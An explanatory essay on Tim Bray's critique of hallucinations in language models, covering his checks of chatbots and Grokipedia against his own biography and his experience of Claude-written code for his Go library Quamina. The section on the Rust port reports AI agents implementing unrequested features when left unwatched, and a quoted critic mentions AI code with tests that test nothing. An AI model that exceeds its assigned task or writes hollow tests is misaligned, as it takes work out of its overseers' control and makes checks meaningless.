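# Tim Bray on errors and hallucinations in large language models

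## Tim Bray and his case against trusting language models

Tim Bray is a Canadian software developer, born in 1955, who co-wrote the specification of XML, a widely used format for storing and exchanging structured text. Since March 2023 he has also written on his blog, *ongoing*, about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His main complaint is that their answers mix fact and plausible falsehood in the same even tone, so readers cannot tell which sentences to doubt.

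Bray took up the subject after four decades in software, much of it spent on text and search. According to his résumé, he managed research for the New Oxford English Dictionary project at the University of Waterloo in the late 1980s, then co-founded Open Text, where he built one of the first popular web search engines. He wrote the XML specification, published in February 1998, with Jean Paoli and C. M. Sperberg-McQueen. His author page lists later jobs at Sun Microsystems (March 2004 to February 2010), Google (March 2010 to March 2014), and Amazon (December 2014 to April 2020). At Amazon he worked on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, and rose to vice president before he quit over the firing of whistleblowers. He has kept his blog since 2003.

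Tim Bray has never built a language model, and in *Money AI Bubble* (2024) he described himself as "an educated amateur" who had not looked closely at the mathematics. His case therefore has to depend on what the output is like for the person reading it.

### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given text in a likely way. A chatbot passes the user's question to the model and displays the continuation as an answer. Bray usually calls such products generative AI, or GenAI, a term that also covers systems that produce pictures. A likely continuation is often true, but the procedure does not guarantee it. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations range from an invented court case to a single wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography.

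Grounding means the system first searches for documents and then bases its answer on them, usually with citations. Abstention means the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system makes statements with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are true. Calibration differs from accuracy. A system that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence is well calibrated, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time and always sounds certain is not. Much of Bray's case amounts to preferring the first kind of system to the second.

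### From scorn to uncertainty

Bray started his first software job during the AI craze of the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth-Generation project was supposed to produce computers that would run Prolog, a programming language based on logic, at enormous speed. In *The LLM Problem*, Bray (2023) recalled that he could not understand the idea and was arrogant enough to conclude that it was nonsense. He was right, "more or less by accident", and came away with what he calls an attitude problem about AI. The "knowledge-based systems" of the 1990s did not improve it.

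Bray changed his mind in 2019, while working next to the AWS team that built predictive scaling, which forecasts the load on a customer's computers so that extra machines are already running when a surge arrives. The team took a very long time to tune the model, but its forecasts became "frighteningly accurate" up to 72 hours ahead. Bray took this as objective evidence that machine learning was useful for something, which was more than he would grant to blockchain. The success was also easy to recognise, because a load forecast can soon be compared with the actual load, whereas a chatbot's paragraph about history goes untested unless somebody checks it.

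When Bray first wrote about chatbots, in March 2023, he described himself as "dubious but uncertain". He was already impatient with some of the standard dismissals, including the claim that LLMs are only expensive Markov chains. A Markov chain, in its simplest textual form, picks each next word from a table of which words tend to follow the last few. Bray called the comparison "a dangerous oversimplification or, in other words, wrong". A year later he explained why. He was impressed that models consistently address the substance of what a user asks, even when the answer is incorrect, and he thought critics overlooked the engineering this takes.

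Bray also does not rule out that a machine could, in principle, understand language. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following rules. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding, which Bray thinks is "just wrong". Bray wrote that if a system convinces educated and sceptical observers that they are talking to a real intelligence, the only safe hypothesis is that they are.

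Bray tested the chatbots himself, which set him apart from critics he admires. Emily Bender, a linguist and a lead author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was urging people not to test OpenAI's models, on the grounds that they would be working for the company for free. Bray told his readers that they were not qualified to publish an opinion on LLMs until they had read that paper.

### The argument

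Bray has not set out his case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from his posts of 2023 and 2024.

1. Language models state falsehoods that sound plausible.
2. Nothing in the output marks which statements are doubtful.
3. A reader who is not an expert on the subject cannot pick out the false statements by reading.
4. Therefore nobody should rely on the output without checking it.

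Bray supports the first premise with his own tests of chatbots on subjects he knows well, including himself. He also suspected the training data, remarking in 2023 that "the truth is paywalled and the bullshit is free". He expected companies to train on free material because curated material costs money.

Bray expected errors from new technology, and errors alone did not bother him much. It bothered him "a lot" that the model "gives no warnings, cites no sources, and provides no confidence interval". His argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose an answer contains twenty statements, two of them false. If the system flags four as doubtful, including the two false ones, the reader has four things to look up. If it flags none, the reader has to look up all twenty, which is roughly the research that the chatbot was supposed to save.

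The third premise concerns the plausibility of the errors. In April 2024, in the post *Meta.ai Oh My!*, Bray complained that a chatbot's answers about him were "terrifyingly plausible, and presented in a tone of serene confidence". They credited him with things he might well have said or done, but had not. An error that fits what readers already half expect is harder to notice than an absurd one. Bray could catch these errors because he was the subject, but the people best placed to spot such mistakes are also those who least need the answers.

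One objection is that the argument would also condemn newspapers and human experts, who make mistakes and seldom mark them. A partial reply is that a writer has a name and a record, so readers can learn over time which writers to trust. Bray called a chatbot's prose a "smoothed-out voice from nowhere", and he applies the same standard to code. In *GenAI and OSS opinion*, Bray (2026) explained that he seriously considered an AI-written contribution to his project because he knew the man who submitted it and had seen evidence of his competence. The reply is only partial because a model also builds up a record. If somebody measures its error rate on a given kind of question, readers have some basis for trust even when no single sentence carries a warning. The rate doesn't identify which sentences are wrong, but it may be low enough for a casual purpose.

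The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since output that needs checking can still be useful. In the same 2023 post, Bray predicted "quality applications" and gave the example of reading picture descriptions aloud to blind people. That example is hard to reconcile with his argument, because a blind listener cannot compare the description with the picture, and he did not address the problem. Perhaps a fallible description is better than none, but then the case against relying on unchecked output depends on what the user would otherwise have.

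### The demand for error bars

Scientific graphs often use error bars, short lines through the data points, to show how uncertain each measurement is. A length of 9.8 centimetres is less certain with an error bar of 3 than with one of 0.1. Bray ended the April 2024 post by observing that AI products generally lack error bars, and that he did not see how relying on a technology without them could be "sane or safe".

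Error bars show a range around a measurement, but a range makes no sense for a statement that Bray held a given job, which is either true or false. The nearest equivalent is a probability that the statement is true, and that probability has to be calibrated as well as displayed. Pete Forman, a reader of the post, feared that if LLMs began to tag their results with uncertainty, the tags would be "as synthetic as the results themselves". The bars on a graph come from a procedure such as repeating the measurement, whereas a chatbot that appends "90 per cent sure" to a sentence may only have generated another likely string of words. Someone has to check such figures against the truth over many questions before they can be called error bars, and a model that printed badly calibrated ones would arguably be worse than one that printed none.

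Bray traced the trouble to something he had already discussed "under the heading of 'Meaning'" in his February 2024 post on the investment bubble. There he describes the human mind as a language-processing system joined to other equipment: a store of facts and recollections, a very slow calculator, and facilities for estimation, prediction, speculation and invention. He calls this other equipment "meaning". He argues that generative models have captured much of the structure of language, enough to meet their objective of reliably producing "plausible output", but lack the other equipment.

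He pointed readers to *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages. It can make small talk, but it fails when one of them needs practical help with objects it has never encountered. Bray did not agree with everything in the paper. He accepted that engineers could give software databases of facts and perhaps, some day, the other faculties, though he thought anyone who expected this to be easy was a fool.

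So the "Meaning" passage offers a cause for the first premise, because a system that is good at form and poor in facts will produce falsehoods in excellent prose. It may also explain the second. Bray lists estimation among the missing faculties, and a system that cannot estimate has no obvious way to judge how reliable its own sentences are, though he did not draw that link himself. In 2024 he was "still waiting for progress", and his later forecast that nobody will eliminate hallucinations is more pessimistic.

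### What would answer him

Citations weaken the claim that the output gives the reader nothing to go on. In 2023, after checking the footnotes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot put under its answers, Bray was "suddenly prepared" to think of it as a "mostly-safe maybe-useful tool". Footnotes make checking easier for non-experts by showing them where to look, but they don't mark the doubtful sentence or protect a reader who never follows the links. Grounding answers in documents may also reduce the number of falsehoods, if the documents are good and the model keeps to them. Bray could confirm that Bing's text was consistent with the pages it listed, but he could not tell whether it had really worked from them.

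Tests apply mainly to code, and they bear on the third premise because a machine does the checking that the reader cannot. In *AI Angst*, a post of June 2025, Bray described the method, crediting an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek. The user asks an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, to write some code. The model sometimes hallucinates, and the code then does not compile, meaning the computer cannot translate it into a working program, or it fails its unit tests, small programs that check for expected results. The agent throws the code away and prompts the model again. Bray asked who cares if this takes 25 prompts. Clive Thompson made a similar point in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2026, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Thompson wrote that programmers can "tether their A.I.s to reality" by demanding that agents run the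 code they write.

A test catches only the faults its author thought to test for, so passing is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Bray called the compiler and unit tests "good starter guardrails" and relied on skilled reviewers to catch the remaining errors, as he did when models wrote code for his own project. Automated checks like compilers and unit tests are also hard to apply to prose, because no compiler rejects a false sentence. Doug K, a commenter on the 2026 post, noted that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules of the game alone, and objected that general intelligence has "no game rules".

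Abstention addresses the first two premises together. A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong states fewer falsehoods, and declining gives users the warning they otherwise lack. This depends on calibration, since a model that misjudges its own reliability will withhold correct answers and keep giving wrong ones. A model that abstains often is also less useful, and some users will prefer a doubtful answer to none. Bray closed his first post on the subject by applying the rule to himself: "It's really, really OK to say 'I don't know.'"

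### Cost, jobs and carbon

Bray also objects to the AI industry on grounds that none of these remedies would address, including its carbon emissions and its threat to jobs. A model that never erred would still use electricity, and would probably replace more workers than a faulty one. Bray began *AI Angst* by citing $306 billion of venture capital in AI start-ups and $75 billion of planned spending by Google, and compared those sums with the one extra dollar per user per month that Google was now charging his family's account. He complained that discussions of AI ignored its carbon emissions, and called its effect on education toxic, but still considered himself a moderate on the technology itself. A month later, in *The Real GenAI Issue*, Bray (2025) regretted having published a light piece about a small programming problem while ignoring what he now called the two central issues, what AI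 is meant to do and what it really costs. In passages quoted in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage carries, he answers that executives "think they can discard armies of employees" and that data centres will emit greenhouse gases on a massive scale. Some commenters there disputed the carbon claim, and one estimated that a model's answer had about the impact of a couple of Google searches. Another replied that data centres already used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and were growing fast. In February 2026 Bray repeated his objections about jobs, carbon and inequality but saw a plausible case for exempting software development, partly because the world's 21 million or so developers are too few to make a detectable difference to the global carbon load.

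## What he found when he checked chatbots, Bing and Grokipedia for facts

Bray's evidence on factual answers comes mainly from three tests he ran between March 2023 and October 2025. Each time he chose a subject he knew better than almost any of his readers. The first test covered two episodes of history, and the others covered his own career.

### GPT-3 and Bing, March 2023

Bray (2023) started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that answered from its training alone and cited no sources. He hoped it might imitate him, since he had put more than two million words on the web, but asking for his opinions or for a paragraph in his style "yielded no joy whatsoever". He then asked about two niche historical topics, the sexuality of T. E. Lawrence (the British officer known as Lawrence of Arabia) and the Demerara rebellion, an 1823 uprising of enslaved people in what is now Guyana. GPT-3 gave a useful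 basic introduction to both, but its answers about specific facts were "horribly and confidently wrong".

Bray did not publish these questions or answers, so nobody can repeat his checks. The pattern is still believable. Many pages outline Lawrence's life, so a likely continuation of such text will usually be right, while a detail of the Demerara rebellion may appear in only a few books.

He asked the new Bing chat, which combined Microsoft's search engine with OpenAI's GPT-4, about the same subjects. This time he found no gross errors and one small mistake in the order of events. He called this far better than GPT-3, though he admitted that was a low bar.

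Once Bray had checked Bing's footnotes, he could "hardly express how much difference" they made to him. With GPT-3, he had to judge each sentence from his own knowledge of Lawrence, but a Bing user who knew nothing about Lawrence could open the linked page and judge that instead. It seemed to Bray that Bing ran "a fairly vanilla Web search" and then wrote a neutral summary. If so, the facts come from web pages and the model supplies only the wording, so a careful user can treat the answer much like a list of search results. Bray also used Bing that way for programming. When he asked how to remove duplicates from a certain kind of list in Go, Bing pointed him to useful discussions he had missed.

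During the Lawrence conversation, Bing repeated almost word for word some text that Bray had added to Wikipedia. He wasn't sure this was wrong, since the passage met Wikipedia's standards for citation. But it complicates the test, because an expert who recognises his own sentences and finds them correct learns that the system picked a good page, and only a little about how it would do on a subject where the available pages are bad. A lay reader who compared Bing with Wikipedia might also have thought that two independent sources agreed, when Bray had written the text in both.

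Bing had a newer model than GPT-3 as well as a search engine, so Bray's comparison also cannot show which of them removed the errors. His argument for footnotes still holds, because it depends only on how easily a reader can check an answer.

### Meta AI, April 2024

Thirteen months later Meta launched an assistant built on its Llama 3 model. Bray asked it "What does Tim Bray think of Google?" once on his phone and once on his computer. Both answers were badly wrong, and he published seven corrections.

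Some of the assistant's errors concerned Bray's career. He is not a computer scientist, was never a vice president at Google, and never had "Engineer" in his title there. The assistant also cited a blog post called "Goodbye, Google", which he did not write. His real farewell post, *Leaving Google*, did not discuss advertising or China, and its only criticism of the company was about where its headquarters was located. The assistant put the phrase "advertising-based business model" in quotation marks, but it appears nowhere on his blog. It described his views as "complex and multifaceted", while he considers himself "embarrassingly mainstream". It also said he had criticised Google's decision-making and praised its open-source work, but he could find no instance of either.

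Most of these errors are close to something true. Bray did leave Google and write a post about leaving. He had been a vice president, but at Amazon, and he did turn against the big technology companies, but only around 2020. The statements would have seemed plausible to someone who knew a little about him.

Some of the errors are also harder to expose than others. Anyone can search the blog for the invented quotation and find that it isn't there. To show that Bray never praised Google's open-source activities, a stranger would have to read everything he has published, and still wouldn't know what he had said in talks. Bray himself wrote only that he could "neither recall nor find" an example.

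He asked whether it was fair to judge a product by one example. He answered that first impressions matter, and that he had gotten the same result when he asked the assistant "a bunch of other general questions", which he did not print either.

One reader, Ed Schechter, put the same question to ChatGPT and reported fewer demonstrably wrong historical claims. The answer he pasted under the post is mostly general: Bray has criticised Google over privacy, market dominance and its influence on web standards. Its only dated event is his departure from Amazon in 2020. It may have fewer errors partly because it contains no job titles or quotations that could be wrong. Schechter apparently couldn't judge the answer himself, since he asked Bray whether it was correct. Another reader, Len Bullard, ran a similar test on ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot. He thought their answers about people were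 little better than gossip but found them "pretty good" on well-vetted topics, which suggests that Bray may have chosen a hard subject.

### Grokipedia, October 2025

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Grok, the company's language model, writes the articles. Bray looked up his own entry within a day of the launch. It was more than 7,000 words long, compared with 1,300 for his Wikipedia article, and he was so bored that he closed the page about two-thirds of the way through.

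According to Bray, every paragraph contained significant errors. Some passages contradicted themselves, and other mistakes were so subtle that only he would notice them. His claim can apply only to the paragraphs he read. He described few of the errors, so readers have to take his word for how many there were, but he gave much more detail about one citation.

Bray had served as an expert witness for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The entry credited him with the opinion that users' perceptions of response times strongly affect the market, and cited a 2,857-page FTC filing. Bray spent fifteen minutes searching the filing for terms such as "response time" and "latency" and found no support. He had made the argument, but it was a tiny part of his case, for which he had submitted 425 pages to the court.

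So the sentence was roughly true, but it misrepresented what his testimony was about, and its source was useless to a reader. A checker who marked statements only as true or false would have passed it. Bray's search does not prove that the support is missing, because the relevant passage might use other words. But almost no reader will search 2,857 pages without a page number, and Bray could not find his own argument there.

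Bray found that Grokipedia's article on J. D. Vance attributed a criticism to the writer Sarah Smarsh, with a link to a *New Yorker* piece that does not mention her. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found a statement in Grokipedia that the father of the Canadian singer Feist had died in May 2021, but the citation led to a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs.

Bray thinks people use Wikipedia either for a quick look at the basics about a city or a plant, or to learn in depth what is really known about a subject such as genetic links to autism. He judged that Grokipedia served neither use very well, though he acknowledged that it was only release 0.1. A 7,000-word biography is too long for a quick look, and in-depth reading needs reliable sources.

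Bray describes Wikipedia as the encyclopedia that "anyone who's willing to provide citations can edit". The condition matters because most readers know nothing about an article's writers. They can't rely on reputation, as Bray does when he weighs a contribution from a programmer he knows, so they rely on the sources. The rule also means writers are supposed to find support before adding a sentence. Bray called Grokipedia's citations "sketchy" and complained that it attacked every progressive argument. A bad citation can do more harm than a missing one, since a reader who sees it may assume that somebody has checked the claim.

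### Other people who checked their own entries

Larry Sanger's essay *Grokipedia* gave a more favourable account of the same release. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and now campaigns to reform it, partly because he considers it biased. He too read the entry about himself, and gave it a C. Most of the errors he found were minor, such as wrong emphasis or a plausible but mistaken inference. Some were serious. The entry described his family as only nominally religious, which he called a hallucination. It also summarised his dissertation three times.

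Even so, Sanger thought readers could learn a lot from Grokipedia, and he considered a C impressive for a first version. He argued that an encyclopedia free to use many kinds of source offers richer and more relevant detail, whereas Bray had asked who cares about the details of his work at Sun Microsystems. Both reactions are reasonable because readers want different things, and a historian of Sun might want the paragraphs that bored Bray, provided they were true.

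Sanger also had ChatGPT rate the introductions of articles on eleven controversial topics, from 1 for the most neutral to 5 for the most biased. Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He said that this was not a scientific study and that he had originally picked the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. The exercise also does not address Bray's main complaint, because a neutral paragraph can still cite the wrong document.

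Bray had not counted Grokipedia's errors, but a year after its launch the founder of PolitiFact counted those in his own entry. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reported 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry and none in his 700-word Wikipedia article. A longer article has more room for mistakes, but Grokipedia's rate of about one error per 175 words would still have produced four in an article as short as Wikipedia's. Only seven of the 32 looked to Adair like made-up details. A second entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Adair still saw value in the project. He thought Grok was good at finding details in obscure corners of the web, and that his Wikipedia article dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work.

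Savage (2026), a *New York Times* reporter, similarly found in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the basic facts of his biography were accurate, but some of what Grok had added was false. The accurate facts had apparently come from Wikipedia and his own pages. In a follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026), he reported that Grok deleted one falsehood after repeated attempts and accepted his own blog post as part of the evidence.

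Grokipedia's entries on people may be worse than its entries on subjects. The blog post *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) reports a specialist's check of one subject entry. Every quotation from Tolkien, Lewis and Auden was correct, whereas Meta AI had attributed a false quotation to Bray. The specialist found no outright hallucinations, but called the article "dangerously almost accurate" because of subtler mistakes.

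### How much such tests can show

An expert reading about his own subject can catch errors that no automatic check would. For example, only someone familiar with the testimony could know that response times were a small part of it. Bray may be the best judge available of errors of emphasis and of statements about what a person believes.

Bray's samples are tiny, he chose the questions and examples himself, and he did not tally the results. He compared the lengths of the Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries about him but did not report how many errors the Wikipedia entry had. He also described himself as a "highly biased expert" on T. Bray. His tests show that popular systems made serious errors in answering ordinary questions, but not how often this happens. Sanger, Adair and Savage independently found the same kinds of fault, which supports his findings, although people who find nothing wrong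 with their entries have less reason to write about them.

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) examined 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days. About 56 per cent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the originals. Grok had rewritten the rest much more freely, and most biographies were in that group. Bray's entry was therefore typical of the freely rewritten articles, but a poor guide to the many close copies.

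Triedman and Mantzarlis judged the sources by a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 frequently discussed websites. Sites rated "generally reliable" supplied 12.7 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7 per cent of Grokipedia's. Sites rated "generally unreliable" supplied 2.9 per cent of Wikipedia's and 5.4 per cent of Grokipedia's. Blacklisted sites appeared in 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's. The researchers also found 1,050 links to people's conversations with the Grok chatbot. One is cited for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, in a conversation that begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

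These figures support Bray's word "sketchy", but they don't measure what he tested, because each rating applies to a whole website, whether or not the cited page supports the sentence. Most citations on both sites also lead to domains that the list does not rate. An official court filing is a respectable source by any such standard, so Bray's 2,857-page citation would not have lowered Grokipedia's score.

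In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) came closer to Bray's method by checking individual claims. They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, split each article into short factual claims, and used another model to sort the claims into supported, refuted and undecided. On 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics, the articles written from memory were more factual than Grokipedia's. In a larger set written by GPT-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 per cent of claims were supported, only 1.2 per cent were refuted and 30.5 per cent were undecided. Many of the statements that Bray corrected in 2024 would probably be undecided too, because no reference work records what he has never said about Google.

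All these findings except Adair's and Savage's concern Grokipedia's first release or its first months. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found version 0.2 much less wordy and noted that all earlier studies had used version 0.1. Adair's count in November 2026 suggests that the errors remained after the change, but the site had stopped updating between the spring and late September, so he may have read fairly old text.

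### Whether the links support the answers

Bray trusted Bing's footnotes only after following them. The largest test of that kind for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, the successor to the Bing chat that Bray had tried. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated in July that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem and 31 per cent had problems with sourcing. The EBU (2025) also reported in its press release that 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The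 BBC's results had improved somewhat since an earlier round that year.

More recent work suggests that AI answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less often. In 2026 the AI start-up Oumi analysed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The Decoder reported that, in Oumi's analysis, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent. This may be because a stronger model draws more on its training and less on the pages it links to. Bray had the same doubt about Bing in 2023.

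According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate in a larger sample. They examined 98,020 single claims in 2026 and classed about 11 per cent as insufficiently supported. The two results are closer than they look, because Oumi counted whole answers. If each claim has an 11 per cent chance of lacking support, independently of the others, then an answer with seven claims has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56). Real answers don't fit these assumptions exactly, and the two studies used different material, but the calculation shows how a modest error rate per claim can leave most answers with at least one unsupported claim.

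The links can be worse in specialist subjects. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4 per cent fully supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported it in part, and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. Language models judged the citations from titles and abstracts alone, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. Even allowing for that, a reader who checked only that a cited paper existed would learn little about whether it supported the claim.

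Bray's comparison with web search needs correcting in the chatbots' favour. A chatbot that only searched and summarised should repeat any falsehoods it found. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

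Bray checked the links, but Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links in its answers.

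## What happened when models wrote code for his project

Few readers follow a chatbot's links, but anyone who uses a model's code has to run it, which exposes many of its mistakes. Bray's evidence on code comes almost entirely from Quamina, an open-source library that he writes in the language Go. A program gives Quamina some patterns and then a stream of events, which are small pieces of structured text, and Quamina reports which patterns each event matches. The library is mainly meant to be fast, so Bray cares about details that many programmers could ignore.

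### From a search to a borrowed idea

In March 2023, Bray asked Bing a question about removing duplicates in Go. Programmers usually do this by using each item as a key in a map, a table in which a key can occur only once. Go does not accept a slice, its ordinary kind of list, or any structure that contains one as a key, so those items need another method. Bray compared Bing's help to an automated search of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. A reader named Michael asked Bray about GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Michael thought such tools could work well where correctness matters more than creativity and there are plenty of examples to learn from.

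Bray's first published test of generated code, in July 2025, again involved lists that Go would not accept as keys. Quamina holds many lists of pointers, which are the addresses of objects in the computer's memory. Suppose objects A and B are at addresses 100 and 200. One part of the program makes the list B, A, B, and another makes A, B. Both lists represent the same set, so Quamina should keep one copy of it and use that copy in both places.

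A function can do this by removing repeats and sorting the remaining pointers by address, which turns both lists into A, B. It then builds a key from the addresses, such as "100-200", and looks in a table for a set stored under that key. If it finds one, it returns that set. Otherwise, it stores the new set.

Bray had already written this function when he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for one like it. Claude used the same algorithm. Its code was idiomatic and usefully commented, and came with a decent unit test, though not in a proper Go test file. For the key, Bray had written out each address as hexadecimal text, which takes two characters per byte. Claude instead used the bytes themselves, which made the key half as long, and, in Bray's words, "lied to Go by claiming it was a string".

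Bray used Claude's idea to replace about ten lines of his own function, but did not run its code. He called the AI "not useless", and said the fifteen minutes would be worthwhile only if Quamina called this function very often. He liked the algorithm, but admitted that this was to be expected, since he had written the same one. It may be the only algorithm anyone uses for this job.

A reader, Pascal Costanza, thought the code was incorrect. Go's garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. Some languages' collectors also move objects to close the gaps. Go's currently doesn't, but Costanza pointed out that nobody guarantees this will stay true. If A moved from address 100 to 300, the same set would get the key "200-300", the lookup would fail, and Quamina would store a second copy. The order might even change during a sort.

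Bray answered that pointers to these objects were scattered all over the place, and he could not see how anything could move them without breaking the whole automaton. This does not really answer the objection. A garbage collector that moves objects also updates the pointers to them, so the automaton would survive, but the collector would not update addresses that the program had copied into a key as plain bytes. Bray's original version had the same weakness, because it also built its keys from addresses. The fault may never matter in practice, but an ordinary test would miss it, since the code works as long as Go behaves as it does today.

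### A forecast about where models would help

Bray noticed that Claude had used Go's "unsafe" package, which he had never looked at. This strengthened his suspicion that models would be especially useful for code that calls large application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of commands through which a program uses other software. He gave the example of making an Android app flash the phone's light and vibrate in time with how fast the user shakes it. A competent Android developer could probably add this in an afternoon, but it would take a couple of dozen calls into a "dense forest" of APIs, and a model might fill them in much faster. By contrast, Bray called Quamina low-level, performance-critical infrastructure, and said he would be nervous about having much code in it that he did not thoroughly understand.

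Along the same lines, Bray predicted that autumn in a post called *GenAI Predictions* that code generation would work for application logic and calls to large APIs but would struggle with low-level infrastructure. He opened the post by warning that there was "a pretty good chance that I'm completely wrong".

### Quamina gets twice as fast

The next test of Bray's forecast began in mid-January 2026, when Rob Sayre, whom he had known for years through work on internet standards, started sending pull requests for Quamina on his own initiative. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a maintainer reviews before accepting. Sayre told Bray from the first one that Claude had written much of the code. Bray eventually merged most of them, and he reported in February that Quamina was roughly twice as fast on several benchmarks that measure typical tasks.

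The early changes were routine. A Go program wastes time when it repeatedly allocates new memory, so experienced programmers make a slice big enough at the start, or clear an old one and reuse it. Claude and Sayre found places where Bray could have done this but hadn't. The changes were well commented and did not reduce test coverage. Sayre began to include benchmark runs after Bray asked for them to prove that the gains were real.

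Two later improvements surprised him, one of them to the way Quamina follows its finite automata. A finite automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them as the program reads its input, and a pattern matches if the program reaches a designated state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the program can be in several states at once, and some moves, called epsilon transitions, use up no input. Suppose state 1 has epsilon transitions to states 2 and 3, and state 3 has one to state 4. Whenever the program is in state 1, it must also consider states 2, 3 and 4, which are called the epsilon closure of state 1.

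Bray's code computed a closure when it first needed one during matching, then stored it. But each thread, one of the strands of work that a program runs in parallel, stored its own closures. Eight threads that reached state 1 would therefore do the same calculation eight times and store eight copies of the answer. Claude and Sayre pointed out that the closure depends only on the automaton and not on the input, so the closure of state 1 will be 2, 3 and 4 for every event. Quamina can therefore compute it once, while building the automaton, and keep a single copy for all threads. Bray judged this "not bad, and not trivial".

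The other surprise was a way to calculate the closures themselves with less computation. The program has to keep track of which states it has already visited, or it could go round a loop forever. Bray had kept a list of visited states. Claude and Sayre instead gave every state a number that records the last calculation that reached it, so the program only has to compare two numbers.

This result seems to count against the forecast, since Quamina is exactly the sort of software Bray expected models to struggle with, but there are reasons for caution. Claude was improving a working program that already had good tests and several benchmarks, which is easier than writing one from nothing. Sayre also told Bray that Claude "will come up with good and bad ideas, then I pick them", so the doubling in speed depended on Sayre's judgment as well as Claude's ideas. And Bray's worry in 2025 was about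 code he didn't understand, but he and Sayre both read all of these changes.

The models had also improved between the forecast and the pull requests. In late February Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". That may explain why the forecast held up poorly, but it doesn't excuse it, because a forecast about a technology has to allow for progress.

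A much larger case followed in the summer. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and other people's software depends on it. Its developers used many agents in parallel to port it to the language Rust. In July Willison (2026) described the safeguards: a test suite with a million assertions, adversarial code review, and a rule that when something went wrong the team fixed the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. Anthropic's own coding tool had by then used the port for nearly a month. The tool started 10 per cent faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. After Bun, the forecast looks wrong for infrastructure that comes with a thorough test suite, though it may still hold for new infrastructure that has no tests yet.

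### The port that nobody was watching

Rishi Baldawa, a former colleague of Bray's at AWS, used Claude to port Quamina from Go to Rust. He was familiar with the subject because he had taken over the Amazon project that Quamina descends from. Bray (2026) counted the port as a second useful result, though he had little to add to Baldawa's account of it.

Baldawa reported that while he was "mindlessly kicking off these sessions", the agents began to implement open issues from the Go version on their own. He concluded that agents have to be told what matters, and that "even then they'll misbehave the moment you look away". The extra code may have been good, but nobody had asked for it, and test suites do not normally check whether a change was wanted.

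### What catches the errors

Bray had a much better experience with code than with biographies, even though the same kind of model produced both, mainly because the code was checked automatically. Meta's assistant could attribute a post called "Goodbye, Google" to Bray with nothing in the system to check whether he had written it. If Claude had called an invented Go function in one of Sayre's changes, the compiler would have rejected it and the build would have failed before Bray saw it. Quamina also has unit tests, as well as benchmarks that show when an optimisation doesn't make anything faster.

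Bray quoted the writer Baldur Bjarnason, a fierce critic of generative AI, who complained of pull requests too big to review, "tests that don't test anything" and undergraduate-level security holes. Bray did not deny that these things happen, but he had not seen them in Quamina. He thought a project that neglects clean pull requests, test coverage and review will get a lousy result whether a person or a model writes the code.

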